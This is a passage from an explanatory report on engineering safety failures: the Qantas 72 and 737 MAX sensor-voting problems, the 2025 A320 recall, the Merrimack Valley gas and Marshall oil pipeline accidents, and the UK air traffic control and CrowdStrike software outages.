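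Airbus then redesigned the calculation and added the 1.2-second hold to fix the voting failure, but this change introduced another one. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a new reading when the hold ended.

The safety assessment considered whether a false angle could cause a dive that the crew could not counteract. It found that this could happen only if two data units sent wrong values at the same time, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. That calculation was of little use for flight 72, where one faulty unit was enough. Airbus told the investigators that it had known about occasional spikes but not that one unit could produce many of them on a single flight.

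By the end of 2009, the A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours with one such event. The ATSB notes that this rate was within the range regulators accept for a "hazardous" failure, a category below "catastrophic". Airbus had set itself a stricter target of one event per billion flight hours. If the design had met that target, the chance of an event in 28 million hours would have been about 3%. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but it suggests that the assessment was too optimistic.

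The same data unit had already failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, giving the crew false stall and overspeed warnings. The flight path did not change, maintenance staff found no fault, and the unit stayed in service. Investigating this harmless event more thoroughly might have exposed the problem, as with the generators that tripped in Spain before the blackout, although this fault disappeared whenever someone switched the unit off and on.

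Within eight days of the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed these symptoms. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a sensor for the rest of the flight if its readings keep jumping. The computers still use the average of sensors 1 and 2. By November 2009, all of Qantas's A330s had an interim version of the new software.

The ATSB thinks Airbus could probably have found the gap in the early 1990s by systematically testing how the calculation responded to every type of input, especially when it switched modes. Such testing seems feasible for one small calculation, but the ATSB acknowledges that it would be much harder for a whole flight-control system.

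### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a repeated command

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that these engines made the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall. Regulations require the column to become harder to pull back as a stall approaches, and Boeing met this requirement with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the main horizontal surface of the tail, to push the nose down.

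The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false high reading from that sensor was enough to activate MCAS. Boeing had intended an alert called AOA DISAGREE to be standard and to tell pilots when the sensors differed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

MCAS also repeated its command. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with an electric trim switch on the control wheel, but MCAS reset when they released the switch. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position.

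At low speed, each automatic command could move the stabiliser nose-down by as much as 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. If the pilots then moved it back by only 1 degree, the next command would leave it 4 degrees further nose-down than at the start. After several commands, pulling on the control column was no longer enough to raise the nose, because the column moves only the elevators, which are much smaller than the stabiliser.

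On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement sensor. Boeing's installation test would have revealed the error, but the investigators could not establish that anyone had done it properly. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total to 346 deaths.

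### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The design depended on pilots to recognise a false activation and stop it in time. Boeing's safety assessment assumed they would counter the movement with the trim switch and, if it continued, turn off the motor that drives the stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated how pilots would cope with all the other alerts the same sensor failure could set off. A false angle of attack can also produce a stall warning and incorrect speed and altitude readings, so the crew may have to sort out several apparent problems while the nose keeps dropping.

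Some evidence supported Boeing's assumption. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and the crew used the cut-out switches and landed safely at their destination. After analysing that flight, the FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could deal with it using existing procedures. But this was one success, and the next crew to face the fault had failed to deal with it.

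The FAA still judged the risk urgent, and on 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser until Boeing changed the software. The Ethiopian crash came four months later, and the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. It then required a design in which safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. This was a much better standard because it removed the need to predict how fast a surprised pilot would react.

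### The changes to the software

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding and changes to the aircraft's software.

| Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|
| MCAS uses one sensor | MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS can repeat its command after the pilots use the trim switch | MCAS activates once for each period of high angle of attack, and resets only after the angle falls |
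| Each command moves the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it is | MCAS stops at a position that leaves the pilots enough control through the column |
| No comparison of stabiliser commands between the two flight computers | A monitor compares the computers' commands and shuts down erroneous ones |
| The AOA DISAGREE alert works only with an optional display | The alert works on every aircraft |

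Boeing also added a filter against readings that oscillate, and it revised or introduced eight emergency procedures. The FAA required new training for pilots.

A limit tighter than 5.5 degrees would disable MCAS needlessly, because the two sensors are on opposite sides of the fuselage and their readings differ slightly even when both are working. A looser limit would let larger errors through.

With only two sensors, the computers cannot determine which one is wrong when their readings differ, so they turn MCAS off. This is the "both of two" rule in the table of voting rules, which causes very few false activations but makes the function unavailable more often. That is a good trade-off for MCAS, which matters only in conditions that airliners rarely encounter.

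The limit on movement does not depend on the sensors, so it is a useful defence against common-cause failure. If both sensors gave the same false reading, the comparison would not detect the error, but the limit would still leave the pilots able to control the aircraft.

The monitor addresses a different problem, which engineers found during the review. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* describes it as a theoretical combination of faults that could drive the stabiliser out of control but had never occurred in 200 million hours of 737 flights. The FAA says the problem could involve a fault within a single chip. Comparing angle-of-attack sensors would not catch such an error, because it could arise after the comparison.

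The FAA had approved the original design, so it was partly reviewing its own work. But it also consulted nine foreign regulators and a panel of experts who had played no part in that approval.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without pilot input. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

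JetBlue traced the dive to one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which it replaced. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's report that the autopilot stayed on throughout. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says that the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another.

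Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can change a single binary digit in a chip's memory. If the digit is worth 32, for example, a stored value of 2 becomes 34. Computers can store extra digits that let them detect and correct such a change.

Investigators had considered the same explanation for the faulty data unit on Qantas flight 72. The unit lacked this protection, but they did not have enough evidence to confirm or rule out the explanation. They noted that the radiation level had been normal, although some high-energy particles are always present.

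Where data becomes corrupted determines which checks can catch it. On flight 72, the false values came from a unit that supplied the flight computers, so the computers could, and usually did, compare them with two good readings. The 737 MAX could have made a similar comparison but did not. If a particle changes a value inside the flight computer after the sensor readings have been compared, the command can be wrong even if every sensor is correct. The computer then needs other protection, such as error correction, a second channel that repeats the calculation, or a limit on how far a command can move the aircraft's controls.

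The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family jets in service, according to press coverage quoted in the forum thread *EASA emergency airworthiness directive for A319/320/321 fleet 28Nov 2025*. European and American regulators made the fix mandatory on the day of the announcement. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that the European directive warned of uncommanded elevator movement in the worst case. For most aircraft, the fix was to return to an earlier version of the ELAC software. This suggests the newer version was more vulnerable to corrupted data, since changing the software does not reduce the radiation.

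By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still grounded, according to *single event upset*, a page from Belgium's solar data centre, SIDC. Regulators responded much more forcefully than they had after the Lion Air crash, although the JetBlue incident caused only minor injuries. A forceful response was also much easier this time, because airlines could install a working older version of the software within days, while the 737 MAX had no safe version of MCAS to return to.

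The cause is still not settled. In January 2026 the NTSB reported that a preliminary assessment by Airbus had identified the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor", and it did not mention radiation. The NTSB was still investigating and had sent the computers to their manufacturer, Thales, for examination.

Passengers have since sued JetBlue and Airbus. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they allege that JetBlue already knew of a fault that recurred across its fleet when control switched between ELACs. Their lawyers point out that the French notice mentions the switchover but not solar radiation. That is weak evidence against Airbus's explanation, because the notice contains only preliminary information from the American authorities. Both explanations could also be true, since corrupted data could have caused the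 switchover. But if the passengers are right about earlier incidents, the switchover itself may be faulty, and restoring the older software may not have fixed it.

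## Pipelines: a false pressure reading obeyed and a true alarm dismissed

Pipeline operators use pressure readings to control flow and find leaks. In September 2018, pressure regulators in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, detected falling pressure in a disused pipe and fed more gas into a network that already had enough. In July 2010, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and a leak alarm appeared within five minutes. Control-room staff blamed a harmless bubble in the line and restarted the pumps twice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both accidents. The regulators and the leak detector followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

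### How a gas regulator works

Gas reaches a town at high pressure, and regulator stations lower it. The Merrimack Valley network dated from the early 1900s and had 14 of these stations, which cut the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi. Houses had no regulators to protect their stoves and boilers, which received gas at essentially the same pressure as the mains in the street.

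A regulator is a valve that adjusts itself. A thin pipe called a sensing line connects it to the main on the low-pressure side. When customers use more gas, the pressure in the main falls and the regulator opens further. When the pressure rises above the target, the regulator closes a little.

This works only if the sensing line runs to a pipe that the regulator feeds. If it runs to a pipe that a crew has cut off from the network, the following happens:

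1. The pressure in the cut-off pipe falls.
2. The regulator opens to raise it.
3. The extra gas flows into the live network, so the measured pressure does not recover.
4. The regulator keeps opening until it can open no further.

### The Merrimack Valley, 13 September 2018

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing a cast-iron main in Lawrence with a plastic one. According to the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), the company had installed the plastic main in late 2016 and connected it to the network, but kept the old main in use. The sensing lines of the regulator station on Winthrop Avenue still ran to the cast-iron main. This was safe while gas could flow between the two mains, because that kept them at the same pressure.

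Shortly before 16:00, a contractor's crew about half a mile from the station closed the valves on the bypass pipe between the mains and cut the pipe. Pressure in the cast-iron main began to drop, and the Winthrop Avenue regulators opened fully.

The company's control room in Columbus, Ohio, recorded a sudden rise in pressure at 15:57. A high-pressure alarm followed at 16:04, when the pressure was about a quarter above normal, and another came a minute later. The controller phoned a technician at 16:06. Staff there could do little more, because they could monitor the network but not operate its valves. By 16:11 the Lawrence fire department was receiving emergency calls.

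Technicians set out to check all 14 stations. At 16:30 one of them heard a large flow of gas at Winthrop Avenue and shut off the regulators there, 33 minutes after the pressure began to rise. At 17:19 the pressure in a nearby house was still 2.5 psi, about five times the normal level.

The accident damaged 131 buildings. Most of the damage came from fires started by gas appliances, although explosions destroyed several homes. An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the car he was sitting in, and 22 people went to hospital. Officials asked more than 50,000 residents to evacuate. Columbia Gas cut off 10,894 customers, some as a precaution, and took three months to restore most of the service.

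### Why the backup regulator opened too

Each station had two regulators in series, a "worker" that normally controlled the pressure and a "monitor" behind it as a backup. Gas had to pass through both, so if the worker stuck open, the monitor could still hold the pressure down.

At Winthrop Avenue, both sensing lines ran to the cast-iron main, so both regulators measured the same falling pressure and opened. Tests after the accident found nothing wrong with either regulator. This was a common-cause failure, and comparing the two readings, as aircraft computers do with their sensors, would not have exposed the error because the readings agreed.

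The station met the federal rules, which required a design that would prevent a single incident, such as an explosion or a vehicle crash, from making both devices fail. But the NTSB had investigated seven earlier accidents in which high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network, and one, in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, was nearly identical. A gas company there isolated a section of cast-iron main with the sensing lines still attached. The regulators opened and sent too much pressure to more than 750 customers' service lines.

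Two regulators can also fail together for other reasons. In January 2018, eight months before the accident, debris in both regulators at a station in Longmeadow, Massachusetts, let the pressure rise to 2 psi. The station belonged to the same parent company, NiSource.

### How the plan missed the sensing lines

The crew followed its written instructions exactly. It had completed twelve similar connections on the project, but this was the first job that took an old main out of use, and the instructions did not mention moving the sensing lines.

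The engineer who wrote the plan had about a year's experience when he was assigned it. He relied largely on the company's digital maps and could also consult its station drawings, but neither showed sensing lines. The lines were shown in paper records and in books that technicians in the measurement and regulation department kept in their vehicles. That department maintained the stations, but its signature on the project's review form was optional. Engineering and construction staff signed the form on three dates between March 2016 and December 2017, but nobody from the department did. The managers who approved the project did not check each step.

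Some people knew that the lines had to be moved. In October 2016 the construction leader mentioned it in an email to the measurement and regulation department, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone issued a work order for it. City restrictions then delayed the project for more than a year, and nearly all the staff changed.

NiSource named the delay as a contributing cause. The NTSB disagreed, arguing that the same work order would have caused the same accident two years earlier. The NTSB may have been too confident, since people who knew about the sensing lines were still on the project in 2016. But if NiSource is right, the town's safety depended on a few employees' memories, which is itself a serious defect.

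After a crew nearly hit a sensing line in 2014, NiSource warned its staff that breaking or isolating one would make a regulator open, with possibly catastrophic results. But it required crews to consult the measurement and regulation department only when they dug within 25 feet of a station, and the crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away. The NTSB thinks NiSource would have found the problem with a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences.

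### How an oil pipeline detects a leak

The pipeline that burst at Marshall, Line 6B, carried crude oil 293 miles from Indiana to Ontario. Its owner, Enbridge, controlled it from Edmonton, Alberta, and monitored it for leaks by material balance, which compares the oil entering a section of pipe with the oil leaving it:

imbalance = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in the oil stored in the pipe.

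Nobody can measure the stored oil directly, so Enbridge's software used a hydraulic model to estimate the effect of conditions inside the pipe from readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density. An alarm appeared if the imbalance exceeded a threshold.

The software calculated the imbalance over five minutes, 20 minutes and two hours. A large leak shows up in five minutes, but a small one takes longer to stand out from meter errors. At a flow of 400,000 gallons an hour, for example, a 1% leak loses about 330 gallons in five minutes and 8,000 in two hours.

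The method has trouble with column separation, in which the pressure drops so low that some of the oil turns to vapour and forms a bubble in the pipe. When the pumps restart, oil fills the bubble instead of reaching the far end. More oil goes in than comes out, and the pressure beyond the bubble stays low, as with a leak. But the bubble eventually fills, and the pressure then recovers.

The alarm clears when the oil stops flowing, whether the pipe is intact or broken, so stopping the pumps does not help to tell the two apart.

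### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Line 6B burst on 25 July 2010, while an operator was stopping the pumps at the start of a planned ten-hour shutdown. Cracks had grown in the pipe under a protective coating that had come loose. The times below are in US eastern time and come from the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release, Marshall, Michigan* (2012).

| Time | Event |
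|---|---|
| 17:58 | The pipe bursts; three alarms appear, and the Marshall pump station shuts down automatically |
| By 18:03 | A five-minute leak alarm appears, then clears as the flow stops |
| 18:05 | The leak-detection analyst attributes the alarm to a bubble |
| 21:25 | A resident reports a strong smell to the emergency services; firefighters find no source |
| 04:04 | Staff restart the line; leak alarms begin at 04:12 |
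| 05:03 | Staff stop the line |
| 07:20 | Staff restart the line again; leak alarms begin at 07:36 |
| 07:52 | Staff stop the line |
| 10:16 | A regional manager advises against sending someone to inspect the line and accepts a third restart |
| 11:17 | A gas company employee reports oil in a creek |
| 11:18 | Staff close the valves on either side of the break |

About 843,000 gallons of oil spilled, and some of it reached the Kalamazoo River. The two restarts, which lasted about an hour and a half in total, accounted for 683,000 gallons, or 81% of the spill. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by July 2012. Enbridge's emergency plan had assumed that staff would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes.

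### Why the staff believed in a bubble

Enbridge's leak-detection analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. One analyst told the NTSB that bubbles caused about three in five of these calls. Even if the company had suffered one large rupture every year, fewer than one call in a thousand would have been about a rupture. A bubble was therefore the sensible first guess. Fault detectors on power lines have the same base-rate problem.

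The analysts received only a few calls per shift and had time to investigate each one, so they were hardly overloaded. But most alarms had a harmless explanation, and the staff came to expect one. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance on leak detection had warned that too many alarms would damage a system's credibility and could make operators complacent. Enbridge's control system also used the same sound for every alarm, however urgent, and the company's training simulators did not include leak-detection alarms. Most of the operators had seen leaks only in exercises.

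The company-wide average was a poor guide to this line. Line 6B had produced only three alarms caused by bubbles in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. Bubbles tend to form where a pipe crosses high ground, and the land around Marshall was fairly flat.

Nor did the staff give enough weight to the evidence that accumulated during the restarts. A simple rule describes how much each new piece of evidence should count:

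new odds of a leak = old odds × (chance of the evidence with a leak ÷ chance of the evidence with only a bubble).

The alarm clearing after the shutdown should not have changed the odds of a large leak, because it would have cleared whether there was a leak or a bubble. The failed restart was much more informative. A shift leader had estimated that the bubble would take 20 minutes to fill, but after nearly an hour of pumping the pressure beyond Marshall had still not recovered. If only one bubble in 50 would behave this way, but every large leak would, odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1 to 20. A bubble would still be more likely, but a one-in-21 chance of a major oil spill is ample reason to keep a pipeline shut until someone has inspected it.

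The missing oil was further evidence of a leak. By about 05:00 the terminal at the far end had received 71,000 gallons, while the operator reported that about 396,000 gallons an hour were flowing into the line. Half an hour at that rate would have put in nearly three times as much oil as had arrived. Under Enbridge's procedures, operators had to treat a difference of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

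The analyst on duty during the restarts called the alarms "false" because the software was unreliable when the pipe contained a bubble. This reasoning was circular, because the evidence for a bubble came from the same software, which would also have indicated one after a large loss of oil. Nobody had updated the software to account for a closed pump station upstream, and this omission may have produced extra signs of a bubble.

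During the first restart, the operator said that the line might be leaking, and after the second he said, "Something about this feels wrong." The operator at the receiving terminal also raised the possibility of a leak. But the supervisor and shift leaders deferred to the analyst, although the analyst's instructions were to report that the software was unreliable and let the operator decide whether to start the line.

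Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its staff attributed alarms from a broken pipeline in Minnesota to a bubble and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes, but by 2010 staff were used to exceeding the limit. During the first restart, a shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure that started the ten-minute count only after the estimated time for filling the bubble had passed.

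The lack of calls from the public also reassured them, as the absence of a warning had reassured people in Ohio in 2003. "We haven't had any phone calls," the regional manager said at 10:16, about an hour before the gas company employee rang. Residents had been calling the local emergency number since the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge. The firefighters had searched with a gas detector that probably could not detect the oil except at very close range. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated.

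### Where a person would have helped, and where a machine would

In the Merrimack Valley, the pressure regulators responded to a misleading reading before anyone could intervene. A technician stationed at Winthrop Avenue could have shut them as soon as the flow became unusual. A former employee told investigators that technicians used to stand by at stations during work on the mains, but NiSource denied ever having such a policy, and the NTSB found no document showing which account was correct.

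The crew had another chance to catch the problem on their own gauges. The workers said they had confirmed that the pressure was normal before they removed the bypass, but they saw it rise within minutes of the removal. If they had waited longer after closing the bypass valves, they might have noticed the problem before they cut the pipe, while they could still reopen the valves.

An independent automatic device would have been more dependable than either. A slam-shut valve closes when the pressure is too high, and one that measured the live main would have cut off the gas even with both regulators wide open. After the accident, NiSource began installing automatic pressure-control equipment and remote monitors on all its low-pressure networks. In the Merrimack Valley, it also switched to a high-pressure network with a regulator at each house, so a fault in the main is unlikely to affect many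 homes at once.

At Marshall, people had plenty of time to check the alarm, and their checking made the outcome worse. The line was already shutting down when it burst, so an automatic shutdown would have helped mainly during the restarts. Enbridge could have programmed its computers to enforce the ten-minute rule and block another start until someone had inspected the pipe. The pumps averaged about 7,500 gallons a minute, so a ten-minute limit would have held the first restart to about 75,000 gallons. With that limit and no second restart, the total spill would have been about 235,000 gallons, a little over a quarter of the actual amount.

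Automatic shutdowns would also have stopped pipelines that weren't leaking. Many of Enbridge's leak alarms came during starts and stops, so a system that shut down a line at every alarm could have caused more alarms when the line restarted. A narrower trigger, such as an alarm that persisted while the pressure failed to recover and more than 10% of the oil was missing, would have prevented many of these false shutdowns. Stopping an oil pipeline mostly delays deliveries, so a fair number of false shutdowns would be acceptable if they prevented a spill like this one.

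### What the rules require

*Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), a rule from the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), addressed slow responses to ruptures. It covers most new and entirely replaced onshore pipelines that are at least six inches in diameter and carry hazardous liquids or transmit gas. Operators must install valves that close automatically or by remote control, or use equivalent technology. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, they must shut off a ruptured section as soon as practicable, and no more than 30 minutes after identifying the rupture.

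The 30 minutes begin when the operator identifies the rupture, which may be long after the pipe breaks. At Marshall, staff closed the valves one minute after the telephone call, so they would have met this limit even though the pipe had broken 17 hours earlier. APGA's *PHMSA Publishes Final Rule for New Gas Transmission* (2022), from an association of publicly owned gas utilities, notes that gas transmission operators must also have written procedures for identifying ruptures and must review each event afterwards. But Enbridge had written procedures in 2010, and its staff did not follow them. The rule also excludes older pipelines that have not been entirely replaced, and Line 6B dated from 1969.

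PHMSA (2024) amended the rule after a federal appeals court decision. The agency has also proposed giving operators more time to make the valves operational, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman.

Rules to prevent another accident like the one in the Merrimack Valley are still not final. Congress ordered changes in 2020, and PHMSA published a proposal in August 2023. An advisory committee backed it unanimously in May 2026 but attached conditions to most parts. According to EnergyWorldNet's *The Distribution Rule Advances*, the conditions were mainly meant to keep the rule within what Congress had required. APGA's Erin Kurilla estimates that the final rule will appear in the second quarter of 2027, with the hardest requirements taking effect around January 2028, as reported by ITS (2026), a pipeline training company.

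ITS expects the rule to require records of where sensing lines run and a formal process for managing changes that could affect overpressure protection. New, replaced or relocated low-pressure regulator stations would need remote monitoring and at least two methods of overpressure protection. PHMSA proposed that operators evaluate the protection at existing stations within a year, a deadline the industry opposed.

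The requirement for two methods will work only if the methods are independent, since Winthrop Avenue already had two regulators. The NTSB had asked for protection that no single operator error or equipment failure could defeat, which is stricter than requiring a certain number of devices.

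## Software failures that stopped every copy at once: UK air traffic control and CrowdStrike

The two gas regulators on Winthrop Avenue failed together because they shared a misleading input. Computers that run the same program, sometimes millions of them, can fail together for the same reason. On 28 August 2023 one unusual flight plan stopped both of the computers that process flight plans for UK air traffic control. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

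The flight-plan software followed fixed rules. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning, but the faulty update contained detection rules written by engineers, which the company describes as separate from its AI models.

### How one flight plan stopped two computers

NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK, receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, which coordinates traffic across Europe. A system called FPRSA-R converts each plan into the older format that the controllers' systems use. It handles more than 800 plans an hour at peak times. In the final report of its own investigation, NATS said FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans since September 2018 without delaying a flight.

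The system has to pick out the part of each route that lies in UK airspace. Eurocontrol's message contains the route twice, first as the airline filed it, which can leave out some waypoints (named positions on the map), and then as a fuller list. Two waypoints in different parts of the world can have the same name.

At 08:32 the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, as Aviation News Online reports. The route passed two waypoints called DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in Normandy. The filed version included the American one. It left out the French one and the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. The plan was valid, but the software processed it as follows:

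1. It found the UK entry and exit points in the fuller list.
2. It searched the filed version for the exit point, which was missing.
3. It moved along the fuller list to later waypoints, including the DVL in Normandy.
4. It searched the filed version for that name and matched the DVL in North Dakota.
5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it, so the software could not extract a UK section.

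The software treated this as a critical error and stopped processing all flight plans. The backup computer took over, received the same plan and failed in the same way. Both had stopped in less than 20 seconds.

NATS lists six features that the flight plan needed to have to cause the failure, and says the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict. But NATS had written a guide to the route logic for the manufacturer, Comsoft, and one step in it would have handled this plan. Comsoft accidentally left that step out of the code. NATS had not made every step in the guide a formal requirement, and the tests checked the final output on large numbers of historical and simulated plans. Nobody can test every combination of features, but a separate test for each step in the guide would probably have exposed the missing one.

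### Why a copy is a poor backup for software

The chance that a main system and its backup both fail is

chance that the main system fails × chance that the backup fails, given that the main system has failed.

For hardware, the chance that the backup fails while the main server is being repaired can be tiny. Suppose each of two servers breaks down about once a year and takes four hours to repair. The chance that the backup breaks down during any one four-hour repair is about 4 ÷ 8,760, or 0.05%, so this would happen about once in 2,000 years. The NATS backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, so it was well protected against this kind of fault.

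The second number is close to 1 for a software fault triggered by an input if the backup runs the same program on the same input. At 800 flight plans an hour, about four or five arrive in 20 seconds. If one plan in 15 million stopped a computer and the two computers failed independently, the chance of the backup also stopping within those 20 seconds would be about one in 3.4 million. In fact, the backup was practically certain to stop. A third copy would not have helped, even with the voting that aircraft computers use to reject a faulty sensor, because all three copies would have agreed.

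Alternatively, a different team can write the backup's software, but this helps less than it might seem because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program and found that several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

A cheaper method is to have the backup skip the flight plan that the main computer was processing when it stopped, and pass that plan to a person. The backup would then have kept running on 28 August, even with the same software as the main computer.

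### Four hours to find one message

The controllers' main system stores four hours of flight data, which gave NATS some time. But flight plans keep changing, so the stored data became less accurate as the morning went on. Staff could enter plans by hand, but far more slowly than the computers, so NATS had to limit traffic to what staff could manage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both computers stop |
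| 08:59 | Engineers try restarting the software |
| 10:12 | NATS decides that a specialist, who has been helping remotely, should come in for a full restart |
| 11:00 | Traffic limit of 360 flights an hour, about 75% of expected demand |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives; several full restarts then fail |
| 12:30 | Limit cut to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts Comsoft |
| 12:58 | Comsoft has the operator isolate the faulty message |
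| 13:00 | Limit cut to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last limits |

The restarts failed because the system that delivers messages to FPRSA-R keeps each one at the front of a queue until FPRSA-R acknowledges it. FPRSA-R had stopped before it could acknowledge the plan, so each time engineers restored the connection, the same plan arrived and stopped FPRSA-R again.

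Staff had set up a "pause queue" to hold back data, but it caught only new messages. They believed nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and searched for a more complicated fault. The error log recorded the time of the failure but did not identify the plan.

Comsoft, which had built both systems and knew how they interacted, isolated the message within 19 minutes of the first call, before anyone understood what was wrong with the flight plan. NATS had waited more than four hours to make that call, and accepts in its report that calling earlier would most likely have shortened the disruption. If NATS had called at 09:30 and the remaining work had taken just as long, automatic processing would have resumed at about 11:18, with more than an hour of stored data left.

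Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights, which cost them over £100 million, according to iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage*. The disruption affected about 700,000 passengers. Aviation News Online reports that 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours and 300,000 had shorter delays. Because it was a bank holiday and most flights were full, the backlog of stranded passengers lasted for the rest of the week.

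### Was stopping the safe choice?

NATS says the system "acted as it should" by shutting down, because otherwise it might have sent wrong information to a controller. It also argues that the software must not ignore or delete a difficult flight plan, since controllers need accurate data on every aircraft. NATS analysed radar data and safety reports and found no safety incidents caused by the failure.

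The software was right to withhold this plan, but it did not need to stop processing all the others. Staff could already enter plans by hand, so the software could have been designed to send them this one and carry on. NATS points out that the software could not identify which plan had caused the error and so could not remove it from the queue. This design weakness explains why the system stopped, but does not show that stopping was necessary.

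A better argument for stopping is that an unexpected error may mean the program's memory is corrupted, so its next output could also be wrong. That would justify one stop and a clean restart, but not running the same flight plan again on the backup and after every restart.

Stopping also created a hazard, because as the stored data aged, controllers became more likely to receive calls from aircraft whose plans they did not have. They would have had to enter the details while directing other traffic. NATS prevented this by limiting the number of flights, which severely disrupted passengers' journeys. A panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority produced the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure*. The panel's chair, Jeff Halliwell, called the incident "a major failure on the part of the air traffic control system", according to Aviation News Online.

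### A security product with two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, detects and responds to attacks on computers. A program called a sensor runs on each machine and monitors activity such as programs starting and files changing. If the activity matches a known attack pattern, the sensor can alert the customer or block the program responsible.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe the whole machine and start early enough to catch malicious software that launches before ordinary programs. If an ordinary program reads memory that it should not, Windows closes only that program, but if a program in the kernel does so, Windows shuts down the whole machine because the kernel may no longer be reliable.

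CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first is a new version of the sensor, which contains program code and machine-learning models and goes through long internal testing and a Microsoft certification programme. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

CrowdStrike's "Rapid Response Content" consists of rules for recognising particular kinds of behaviour. The company sent them in small "channel files" so that it could respond to new attacks quickly without changing the sensor's code. It regarded the files as configuration data and did not release them in stages. Microsoft certified each sensor version with the channel files available at the time, so the certification could not cover files written later.

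A channel file could contain only data, not code, but it could still make the program already on the machine do something it had never done before.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks involving named pipes, which are channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The file that defined this feature allowed its rules to refer to 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

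The mismatch caused no trouble for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to read the missing value. Several checks failed to catch the problem:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
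| Stress test | The test rule matched any value |
| First releases to customers | These rules also had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator, which checked each channel file | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator compared the file only with the definition, not with the sensor's code, and approved it because the file and the definition both had 21 fields.

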